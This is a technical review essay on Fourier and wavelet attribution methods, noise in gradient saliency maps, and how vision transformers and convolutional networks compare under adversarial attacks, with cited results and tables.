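As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and all of that change is due to x. But the output stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Similarly, if a network already assigns "zebra" a probability near 1, slightly stronger stripes may not change its output, even if it would fail to recognize the zebra without them.

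The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the total change in the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, which gives the correct contribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

### Adding location

Because Fourier waves cover the whole picture, none of these methods can show whether the important fine detail is on the animal or in the grass behind it. Wavelets can. The simplest wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ with a scaled average and a scaled difference:

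a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2
d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Applying this step to every pair separates a row of pixels into a coarser version and its finest detail, and each difference still belongs to a particular place in the row. For example, the row (4, 4, 6, 2) has differences of 0 and 2.83, so its fine detail is all in the right half. Repeating the step on the averages gives detail at twice the scale, and so on. For images, the transform runs along both rows and columns, which separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

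The Wavelet Attribution Method takes the gradient for each of these coefficients. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, write it as

γ(z) = | ∂f_c(x)/∂z | = | ∂f_c(x)/∂x · ∂W⁻¹(z)/∂z |,

where z is the list of wavelet coefficients and W⁻¹ turns them back into an image. This is the chain rule again. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (3, −1). Raising a raises both pixels equally, while raising d raises the first and lowers the second. The new gradients are therefore

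for the average: (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41
for the difference: (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83.

The model is twice as sensitive to the difference between the pixels as to their average, and so to the finer detail.

That does not show which of the two the model relies on. Suppose the model is linear and the pixel values are 0.6 and 0.4, so that a ≈ 0.71 and d ≈ 0.14. The average then contributes 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1.0 to the score, and the difference contributes 2.83 × 0.14 ≈ 0.4. A version of the wavelet method based on integrated gradients gives these contributions when the baseline is zero.

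The researchers used this second version to compare a standard ResNet with three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. A larger share of the standard network's scores fell on the finest scales. They also used insertion and deletion tests to measure the method's faithfulness, meaning how well its scores match what the model does. An insertion test starts with an empty input, adds the highest-scoring features first, and records how quickly the model becomes confident. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first, so a low result is better. With an EfficientNet on ImageNet, the integrated version scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion. Grad-CAM, the best pixel-based method on insertion, scored 0.364 and 0.303.

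Part of this advantage may come from wavelets themselves. A few coarse wavelet coefficients restore a blurred but recognisable picture, whereas the same number of scattered pixels restores very little. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) support this suspicion with an earlier wavelet method in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*. They measured how well the method's scores predicted the fall in confidence when they removed sets of features. For a ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.191, which is weak but better than for the pixel-based methods they tried. It dropped to −0.037 when they merged the scales to get an ordinary map of locations.

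That earlier method divides the wavelet transform into a grid of 28 by 28 regions, weakens random combinations of them, and measures how much of the variation in the output involves each region, alone or together with others. In a photograph of a fox, the fur inside the ear mattered at a scale of 1 to 2 pixels and the shape of the ear at 2 to 4, while only the overall shape mattered for the hind leg. Adversarially trained networks again relied more on coarser scales. Unlike a Shapley value, a share of the variation has no sign, so a region that hurts the prediction can score as highly as one that helps it.

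### Later methods

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, introduced a faster way to score individual Fourier components, called Fast Fourier Correlation. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the image x by gradient descent until the network's output is closer to a target answer. If X and X′ are the Fourier transforms of the original and the adjusted image, the score of the component at (u, v) is

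A(u,v) = 2 · Re( X(u,v) · X̄′(u,v) ) / |X(u,v)| − |X(u,v)|,

where the bar marks the complex conjugate and Re takes the real part. Writing X′ as X plus a change Δ makes this easier to interpret:

A(u,v) = |X(u,v)| + 2 × (the part of Δ(u,v) that strengthens the original wave).

The first term is the wave's strength in the image, and the second depends on the network's gradient. A wave can therefore score highly because the image contains a lot of it or because the network responds to it.

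The method did well in tests that remove components in order of their scores. These tests measure the area between two curves, one for removing the least important components first and the other for removing the most important first. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the area was 6.59, compared with 2.87 for the best pixel method. But ranking the components by energy alone, without using the network, gave 6.34. For a VGG network, the area was 6.76 for the method and 6.26 for the energy ranking. Most of the advantage over pixel methods thus seems to come from keeping the highest-energy components.

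Liu and colleagues found that a vision transformer needs only about 4 percent of the Fourier components to keep its original answer on 80 percent of ImageNet images, while a ResNet-50 needs about 15 percent. They describe these images as correctly classified, but the test also counted images for which the original answer was wrong. The selected components differ from image to image, and the method selects them by moving each image towards a target answer, which may favour components that support that answer. Natural images are also highly compressible, so a few percent of the components can contain most of the picture. The result shows that a small selection of components is enough, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the rest.

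In another test, Liu's group removed up to 0.1 percent of the components, those with the highest scores, from images that the network had misclassified. This corrected 25 to 28 percent of the mistakes, compared with 3 percent for random removal. Removing the components with the largest amplitudes worked about as well. In one corrected image, the network had mistaken a kite for a bustard. The 15 removed components formed a yellowish pattern, like the background in many bustard photographs. The clearest test of accuracy used artificial data in which each class had a known signal hidden in noise. The method identified the right signal more than 90 percent of the time until the noise became quite strong. These experiments did not compare standard models with adversarially trained ones.

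The Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer uses frequencies in a different way, to produce a better map of important pixels. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, split each image's spectrum at the radius that contains 90 percent of its energy. They then make 20 noisy variants of the image,

xᵢ = F⁻¹( F(x + noise) · [ α · M_low · N₁ + (1 − α) · M_high · N₂ ] ),

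where M_low and M_high select the two bands, N₁ and N₂ are random fields that vary around 1, and α sets the balance between them. They average the gradient over the variants, move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat this ten times. Each pixel's score is the sum, over the steps, of its change multiplied by its average gradient.

The α that gave the best insertion score depended on the network. It was 0.1 for MaxViT-T and 0.4 for Inception-v3, values that favour high frequencies, but 0.7 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for both VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. With the best α for each network, the average insertion score was 0.425, compared with 0.403 for an otherwise similar method that treats all frequencies alike.

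Yavari's group suggest that the best α may indicate which band is most informative about a model's decisions. This is loose evidence, because α describes which variants produce a good map, not what the model would do without a band. Maps with higher insertion scores also did not always fit the object better. On MaxViT-T, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's bounding box for 69.2 percent of images, up from 64.4 percent with the older method, but on Inception-v3 the figure fell from 89.4 to 87.2 percent. A poor fit does not prove a map wrong, because a model may rely on the background. All five networks were ordinary ImageNet models, so the study provides no evidence about adversarial training.

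### Reacting to a band and relying on it

Fourier sensitivity and the plain wavelet gradient measure how a model reacts to small changes. Removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients come closer to measuring reliance, but their results depend on how the model treats images with missing parts, a kind of image it never saw in training. Another experiment by Krishnamachari and colleagues shows that the difference between sensitivity and reliance matters in practice.

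They trained networks with a penalty on the gradient's share in unwanted frequencies. One network paid a penalty for sensitivity to anything above a radius of about 37, and another for sensitivity to anything below a radius of about 75. The penalties worked, in that each network's sensitivity moved to the intended range. The researchers then tested the networks on low-pass filtered images. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes:

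| Training | All frequencies | Radius up to 37 | Radius up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| Sensitive to low frequencies | 84.4% | 83.0% | 67.8% |
| Sensitive to high frequencies | 87.3% | 78.2% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 75.8% | 54.3% |

The network in the third row classified 78.2 percent of the images correctly when they contained only frequencies within a radius of 37, about as many as the standard network, even though it should have reacted very little to those frequencies. The penalty had trained it not to respond to small changes in the low frequencies, but it could still recognise objects from those frequencies alone.

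Adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies, but the one tested on ImageNet lost almost as much accuracy as the standard network when the filter removed higher frequencies. The sensitivity and filtering results agreed much better on CIFAR-10. With a filter radius of 5, an adversarially trained network kept 67.5 percent accuracy and a standard one kept 18.6 percent. The claim that adversarial training makes networks rely on low frequencies therefore has stronger support on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

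One way to study reliance is to search for the smallest set of frequencies that leaves a network's performance unchanged. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, learn a mask M that multiplies the spectrum of each image. They minimise

Σ exp( [ L(x_M) − L(x) ]² ) + λ‖M‖,

where L is the network's loss, x_M is the masked image, and λ sets the pressure to keep the mask small. They used small VGG networks and grey images from five ImageNet classes. The mask for an adversarially trained network put more weight on low frequencies than the mask for a standard one, though the shift was uneven across stripe directions.

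They also learned a separate mask for each image that kept very few frequencies. The masked images looked like textures in which people could not recognise the object, but the standard network classified them as well as the originals. When the researchers instead kept only the frequencies that the mask had discarded, people could still recognise the object, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45 percent. Showing both that the selected frequencies were enough for the network and that removing them reduced its accuracy is stronger evidence of reliance than either result alone. However, the method uses the correct label to find each mask, so it may select any frequencies that produce that label, including some that mattered little in the full image.

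A more demanding test is to transplant a signal into an image that lacks it. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes such a test for a network that identifies which of 25 image generators made a picture. The network stayed accurate without low frequencies but failed without high ones. The researchers then combined the high frequencies of a generated image with the low frequencies of a real photograph, an image from another generator or a plain grey image. The generator's high-frequency fingerprint still influenced the network, though more weakly after they scrambled the fingerprint's layout.

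By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of jammed photographs, the wrong labels almost never transferred with it. A generator's fingerprint seems to work largely on its own, whereas an object's fine detail may count as evidence only together with the matching broad shapes. If so, one number per band cannot fully describe what the network relies on. For example, a Shapley value divides the joint effect of two bands equally between them, even if neither has any effect alone.

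## Can an explanation be both readable and faithful when a model uses non-robust features?

Many attribution methods present their scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. The simplest maps score each pixel by the size of the gradient there. For a standard network, the result often looks like static, somewhat denser around the object. Researchers have many ways to clean up these maps, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that the cleaning hides features the model uses.

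A faithful explanation shows what determined the model's output. Standard models rely partly on non-robust features, which people cannot make sense of, so a fully readable explanation of such a model must leave out some of what determined its output. The group conclude that making explanations both readable and faithful requires changing how the model is trained, because changing the explanation method alone is not enough.

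The weakest premise is that people cannot make sense of non-robust features. The definition requires only that an attacker can reverse them. The slight brightness difference between ships and trucks in the earlier example is fragile, but anyone can understand it. If non-robust features are small parts of familiar patterns, as Springer's group suggests, enlarging them might be enough to make them understandable.

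The argument also applies less directly to saliency maps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. Suppose a network recognises a dog by a texture in its fur that people can't see. A map that highlights the dog is readable and marks the correct location, but most people would wrongly conclude that the network had used the dog's shape.

### Where the noise comes from

A more practical objection is that much of the static may not represent features at all. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient-based maps with maps from methods that alter the image and record how the output changes. The gradient-based maps had far more high-frequency energy and generally scored lower on faithfulness tests.

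They traced much of this energy to max-pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small block. On the way back through the network, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value. For a block of four and an incoming gradient of 1, the result might be (1, 0, 0, 0), whereas average pooling would give 0.25 to each position. Over a whole image, max-pooling produces something like a checkerboard pattern.

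In a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, high-frequency energy jumped at the max-pooling steps, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. Untrained versions of the networks showed a similar pattern, so some of this high-frequency noise comes from the architecture rather than from training.

Their remedy, FORGrad, applies a low-pass filter to the gradient before computing the map. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then measured the effect on other images. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better. In the table below, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, VarGrad uses the variance of those gradients, and ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network.

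| Method | ResNet-50, unfiltered | ResNet-50, filtered | ConvNeXt, unfiltered | ConvNeXt, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

The best gradient-free method scored 0.41 on the ResNet-50 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered plain gradient took less than one second.

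The gains come mainly from insertion. In a version of the test that replaced missing pixels with random noise, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Smooth maps might score well on insertion simply because they restore whole patches of the picture at once. To check this, Muzellec's group tested smooth blobs in random places, which scored −0.018, and the same pixels scattered, which scored 0.041. Smoothness alone therefore did not raise the score, but a blob placed on the object might still score well whatever the network had used.

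### Artefact or signal?

Muzellec's group consider the high frequencies uninformative because the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient. That result depends on which changes one tests. The filtered gradient predicts no effect for a change along the discarded part of the gradient, but an attacker might well choose such a change.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the opposite view. They argue that a noisy gradient reflects a network's reliance on high-frequency information, and that smoothing the map amounts to explaining a different, smoother model. They summarise a map by its expected frequency,

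EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's energy at spatial frequency ω. The difference in EF between a map and the plain gradient serves as their estimate of the "explanation gap", or lost faithfulness. For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient had an EF of 0.390 (in units of 1/10,000). SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104.

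They then changed the network itself. Its units used the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has a sharp corner at zero. Replacing it with the smooth curve

(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)), with β = 0.9,

and training again reduced the plain gradient's EF to 0.202, with no gap because nothing had been filtered out. This fits the conclusion of Ilyas's group that readable explanations have to come from changes to the model. However, the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, and so would random noise with the same EF. The gap therefore measures how far a map departs from the gradient's typical frequency, which is only part of faithfulness.

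The two groups disagree partly because they mean different things by "faithful". Muzellec's tests make large changes by adding and removing pixels, while Mehrpanah's standard is the gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes. These can conflict in max-pooling, for example when a block has the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.48 and so outputs 0.50. The gradient attributes the output entirely to the first value, which is right for tiny changes because raising any other value by 0.001 does nothing. But setting the first value to zero lowers the output only to 0.49, the next-highest value. The four Shapley values are nearly equal, at 0.12 to 0.13 each, so a blurred map would describe this block's contribution better than the exact gradient does.

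The noise therefore accurately describes the model's sensitivity, even where the architecture causes it. It may also contain useful features. PGD builds perturbations from gradients, and networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples learned to classify ordinary photographs, which suggests that gradients contain useful features. But those perturbations covered all frequencies, so the useful features could lie entirely in the frequencies that FORGrad keeps.

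One could test this by repeating the experiment with deterministic targets, using perturbations built only from the part that the filter discards. If the new network classified ordinary photographs well, the filter would be hiding useful features. If the new network learned nothing from perturbations that fooled the original one, the discarded part would be more like Nakkiran's bugs. Repeating the test with average pooling would show how much of the result depends on the pooling. Neither study includes such an experiment.

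### Why adversarial training makes gradients more readable

The gradients of adversarially trained models often show recognisable outlines without any filtering. Ilyas's group derive a version of this effect in their model with two Gaussian classes. The standard classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, while the line between the class means points along μ. If the two directions agree, following the gradient moves an input towards the average of the other class. The cosine of the angle between them is

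cos θ = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ / ( ‖μ‖ · ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖ ),

and its lowest possible value, over all choices of μ, is

2√κ / (1 + κ),

where κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. This equals 1 when all the variances are the same and approaches 0 as they become more unequal. Adversarial training with an L2 budget inflates the small variances most, which lowers κ, so the worst-case alignment improves.

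In the earlier example with two measurements, the variances are 1 and 0.0009, so κ is about 1,100 and the worst-case cosine is 0.06. With the variances that adversarial training learns, κ is about 21 and the worst-case cosine is about 0.4. For the actual class means in that example, the cosine rises from 0.11 to about 0.5. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement for every pair of classes, and it covers only linear classifiers. Alignment also does not ensure readability, since the average of many cat photographs is a blur.

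Yin and colleagues suggest that the gradients of adversarially trained networks may look meaningful simply because they are low-frequency. In feature visualisation, researchers adjust an image until it strongly activates part of a network, and they often favour low frequencies to make the result recognisable. If low frequencies also explain why the gradients are readable, a network could have readable gradients without having learned more human-like features.

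The two explanations overlap because class averages in photographs probably differ mostly at low frequencies. To separate them, one could filter a standard network's gradients until their spectrum matches that of an adversarially trained network's gradients, then show people both sets and ask which class each gradient points towards. If people did equally well with both, frequency would be a sufficient explanation.

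Neither account explains why many of these maps are also sparse, with most pixels near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the L-infinity budget. Where a model is nearly linear, an L-infinity attacker with budget ε can change its output by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same L2 length, but their sums are 1 and 2, so this attacker can change the output twice as much with the spread-out gradient, while an L2 attacker can change it equally with either. Training against L-infinity attacks therefore favours the sparse gradient.

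They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a close relative of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks, training approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among such classifiers, it selects one that minimises

average of Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ| + α · (complexity of f),

where α sets the weight on complexity. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, deeper networks trained with larger L-infinity budgets had sparser gradients. L2 adversarial training did not increase sparsity on the measure they used. Sparsity is also different from low frequency, since a single bright pixel has equal energy at every frequency.

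A cleaner saliency map is not necessarily much more faithful. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, who rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. One of the models combined adversarial training with a blur applied to its internal activations. The removal test measures how well a map identifies the pixels that drive the prediction, and higher scores are better.

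| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Removal test, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Removal test, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |

Adversarial training raised the students' ratings by about a point but hardly changed the removal scores. The maps therefore became more readable without becoming clearly less faithful, as Ilyas's group would expect when the model itself has changed. However, the readable maps explain different models, which were about ten percentage points less accurate and which the students trusted more. The maps also changed more relative to changes in the model's output, so adversarial training made them less stable in that respect.

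### What a reader can infer from a noisy map

Noise in a plain gradient map means that tiny changes to scattered pixels would alter the output, which is some evidence that the model is easy to attack but not that it recognised this particular object by its fine detail. Low-pass filtering the photograph tests this more directly. Computing the same map for an untrained copy of the network gives a rough idea of how much noise the architecture produces on its own.

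If the method filters or averages the gradient, a clean map reveals little about whether the model uses fine detail, because the method would have removed the noise either way. A clean map from the plain gradient is more informative, since it suggests the model reacts little to small changes in fine detail. But the model may still use that detail, since Krishnamachari's group found that a network can recognise objects from frequencies it is barely sensitive to.

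## Do the findings hold for vision transformers?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used convolutional networks, and the 2019 experiments with mislabelled images predate the vision transformer. Transformers combine information from across an image differently than convolutional networks do, so an attacker might exploit other frequencies to fool them.

### Averaging and contrast

A convolution multiplies neighbouring values by a few learned weights, some of which can be negative. Self-attention, the step in which a transformer's patches exchange information, computes a new value for patch j as

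zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a value computed from patch i, and aᵢⱼ depends on how well the two patches match. The weights aᵢⱼ are always positive and sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average over patches from anywhere in the image.

Suppose four patches in a row have the values 1, 3, 1, 3. If each patch gives a weight of 0.4 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others, attention turns the row into 1.8, 2.2, 1.8, 2.2. The average is still 2, but the gap between neighboring patches shrinks to a fifth of its original size. A convolution with the weights −0.5, 2, −0.5 turns the same pattern, if it continues on both sides, into −1, 5, −1, 5, which triples the original gap.

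*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) looked for this effect in trained networks. Park and Kim took the Fourier transform of a network's activations, arranged in a grid like the image, and compared the highest frequency with the lowest. On ImageNet, a transformer's attention layers almost always weakened the highest frequency, except near the start of the network, while a ResNet amplified it. They concluded that attention is a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass one. They also added random noise to the images, one frequency range at a time. High-frequency noise did the most harm to the ResNet and low-frequency noise to the transformer.

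*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that the smoothing builds up with depth. On this theory, skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and MLP layers (which process each patch separately) can only slow the loss of high frequencies. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) likewise treats low-pass attention as a defect to correct.

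But a trained transformer need not blur its input steadily. With a skip connection, a layer can subtract the average from each patch's own value, which increases contrast. MLP layers can create sharp edges, for example by setting every value below a threshold to zero, and Park and Kim found that these layers do raise high frequencies. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) tracked the average frequency through the 12 blocks of two ImageNet transformers of the same size. It fell in DINO, which was trained without labels, but rose in DeiT-III, which was trained with them, because DeiT-III's MLP layers added high frequencies in the middle blocks. Briefly retraining only the MLP layers and the final classifier, with a penalty on rising frequencies, made DeiT-III more robust to attacks. Whether a transformer smooths overall therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture.

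These frequencies also differ from those of the image itself, because they describe variation between patches rather than between pixels. A 224-pixel image has 14 patches of 16 pixels along each side, so a pattern can repeat at most 7 times across the patches, compared with 112 times across the pixels. The first layer converts each patch, including its texture, into a list of numbers, and averaging between patches does not necessarily remove that texture. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) trained linear models to predict from a transformer's activations how an image's energy divides among 12 frequency bands. For DINOv2, a successor of DINO, and for CLIP's image encoder, the predictions in every band were better from the middle of the network than from its first layer or its output. If attention removed fine detail layer by layer, the high bands should have become steadily harder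 to predict.

Tests on filtered photographs show that transformers and convolutional networks differ in which frequencies they can use. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that a standard transformer, ViT-B, was more accurate than a ResNet on low-pass ImageNet images and less accurate on high-pass ones. Transformers with some convolution-like parts did better than ViT-B on the high-pass images. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that convolutional networks depend more on high frequencies than transformers do.

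Some of the difference may come from training, however. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) made Fourier heat maps by adding single waves to 1,000 ImageNet images. The median error rate across these waves was 40.4 percent for a ResNet-50 and 7.6 percent for a large transformer, ViT-L/16. BiT, a convolutional network that is bigger than the ResNet-50 and was trained on more data, closed most of that gap without attention layers, with a median of 16.4 percent.

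### Which architecture is harder to attack?

The first comparisons mostly favoured transformers. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found them more robust than convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested publicly available models using AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. The small transformer ViT-S/16 classified 48.1 percent of the images correctly, compared with 13.2 percent for a ResNet-50 variant. At ten times that budget, every model's accuracy was close to zero.

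In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that such comparisons were unfair. Earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, to a ViT-B, with 86 million, and the two had trained on different data in different ways. Bai's group trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, for the same number of passes through ImageNet. Both reached about 77 percent accuracy on ordinary images. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, the transformer was only slightly more accurate, at 22.1 percent to the ResNet's 17.8 percent. At 4/255, both scored zero.

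Adversarial training at first seemed to restore the transformer's advantage. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, DeiT-S scored 35.5 percent and the ResNet-50 scored 26.4 percent. When the researchers replaced the ResNet's ReLU units with the smooth GELU units that transformers use, its score also rose to 35.5 percent. The two models were still trained differently. DeiT-S did much worse with the ResNet's optimiser and without its usual image augmentation, and the ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

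Shao and colleagues defend comparing models as tuned by their designers, since a shared training recipe may suit one architecture better than another. That is reasonable for choosing between finished models, but it can't isolate the effect of attention. Their results show that other factors matter a great deal, because the variation among transformers was larger than the gap they set out to explain. ViT-B/16 scored 39.8 percent under AutoAttack at 0.001, and a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation scored 59.8 percent. Swin-S, a transformer whose attention works within small windows, scored 7.9 percent, less than the ResNet-50 variant.

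More recent models are closer to one another in robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares a ViT-B/16 with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers. Both started from DINOv3 models pretrained on unlabeled images and were then adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table shows their accuracy under AutoAttack. "Synthetic images" are extra training images generated by a diffusion model, and "diffusion features" means that the classifier also learned to match a diffusion model's internal activations.

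| Adversarial training | ConvNeXt-B, L-infinity 4/255 | ViT-B/16, L-infinity 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, L2 2.0 | ViT-B/16, L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| With synthetic images | 54.3% | 54.9% | 43.5% | 50.8% |
| With synthetic images and diffusion features | 56.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% | 55.8% |

Against the kind of attack used in training, the two networks score within about two percentage points of each other, and which one does better depends on the method. The transformer was clearly better against L2 attacks, which neither network had trained on. This could be an advantage of the architecture, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

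Researchers also disagree about whether transformers handle unusual photographs and damaged images better than CNNs. Bai's group found that DeiT-S did better than a ResNet-50 and credited the architecture. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found no clear winner once they included ConvNeXt.

### Attacking magnitude and phase

If ordinary attacks mostly add fine detail, they may simply be better suited to convolutional networks. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) tested this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* with an attack that can work on the waves directly. A wave's strength is called its magnitude, M, and its offset is called its phase, φ. The attacked image is

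X′ = F⁻¹( M · δ_mag · e^{i(φ + δ_phase)} ) + δ_pixel,

where F⁻¹ is the inverse transform. The attacker adjusts just one of the three: δ_mag multiplies the magnitudes, δ_phase shifts the stripes, and δ_pixel changes pixels in the usual way. Each attack minimises

λ · (L2 difference between X′ and X) − (the network's loss on X′),

so a smaller λ allows a stronger attack.

Phase attacks make it easy to change low frequencies, because that is where photographs have their strongest waves. Shifting the phase of a wave of magnitude M by a small angle θ changes the image by about M · θ, so a shift of 0.1 produces a change of 10 for a wave of magnitude 100 and 0.5 for a wave of magnitude 5.

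The pixel attack worked best on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack worked best on the transformers ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, but it was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, and a version trained without that step was more vulnerable to the phase attack. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel attacks but less robust to magnitude and phase attacks. This pattern did not hold for perturbations with a typical size below roughly 1/255. An earlier version of the paper reports similar results with all models trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset.

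The phase attack's spectrum also depended on the target model, with mainly high-frequency distortion for ResNet-50 and mainly low-frequency distortion for the transformers. The method's easy access to strong waves therefore can't fully explain its spectrum. When Kim's group allowed phase changes only at the highest frequencies, the attack became more effective against ResNet-50 but much less effective against ViT-B.

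That first result is odd, because an attacker who may use every frequency could use only the highest ones. The unrestricted search must have missed better perturbations. The same is true of the main comparison, since a pixel attack can in principle produce any image that a phase attack can. The phase attack's success therefore shows that a standard pixel search can miss low-frequency perturbations that fool transformers, and so can make transformers look more robust than they are.

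Kim's group also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9 percent of the combined images to the class of the phase image and 0.3 percent to the class of the magnitude image. ResNet-50 did so for 2.0 and 0.1 percent. Phase determines how waves line up to form edges, so this suggests that ViT-B can recognise an object from its outlines even when the waves' strengths are wrong. ViT-B had also trained on more data, which may account for some of the difference.

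Another of their tests is less informative because reducing every magnitude by 90 percent only dims the picture to a tenth of its brightness and leaves the pattern intact. ViT-B kept 85.6 percent accuracy after this change, which they take as evidence that magnitude matters little.

### Filtering the perturbations

Chen and colleagues also tested three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, on adversarial CIFAR-10 images passed through low-pass filters. When the filters kept only the lowest frequencies, transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary ones, whereas convolutional networks showed almost no gap. The transformers' gap grew quickly as the filters let through middle frequencies. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with four different attacks, including AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks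 on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies.

Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed a gap at low frequencies. However, they kept some accuracy when all frequencies were present, while the standard transformers' accuracy fell to zero.

The result may not apply to full-size photographs, because all the images in this study were small. The finest stripes that a CIFAR-10 image can hold repeat 16 times across the picture, which would count as low-frequency in a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. A CIFAR-10 image also contains only four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so researchers usually enlarge such images for a network like ViT-B/16, which adds no real detail.

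Shao's group did a related test on ImageNet. They made PGD perturbations, kept only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part, and added it to the original image. These are the results for a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255:

| Network | No attack | Low-frequency part | High-frequency part | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
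| ViT-B/16 with ResNet layers first | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency part alone defeated the convolutional networks but not the plain transformers. Putting ResNet layers in front of a transformer made it as vulnerable to high frequencies as a ConvNeXt. The high-frequency part still did more harm than the low-frequency part to every network in the table, including the transformers, but it covered about 36 times as many frequencies. The two parts did almost equal harm to ViT-L/16, so the average low frequency did far more harm to it than the average high one.

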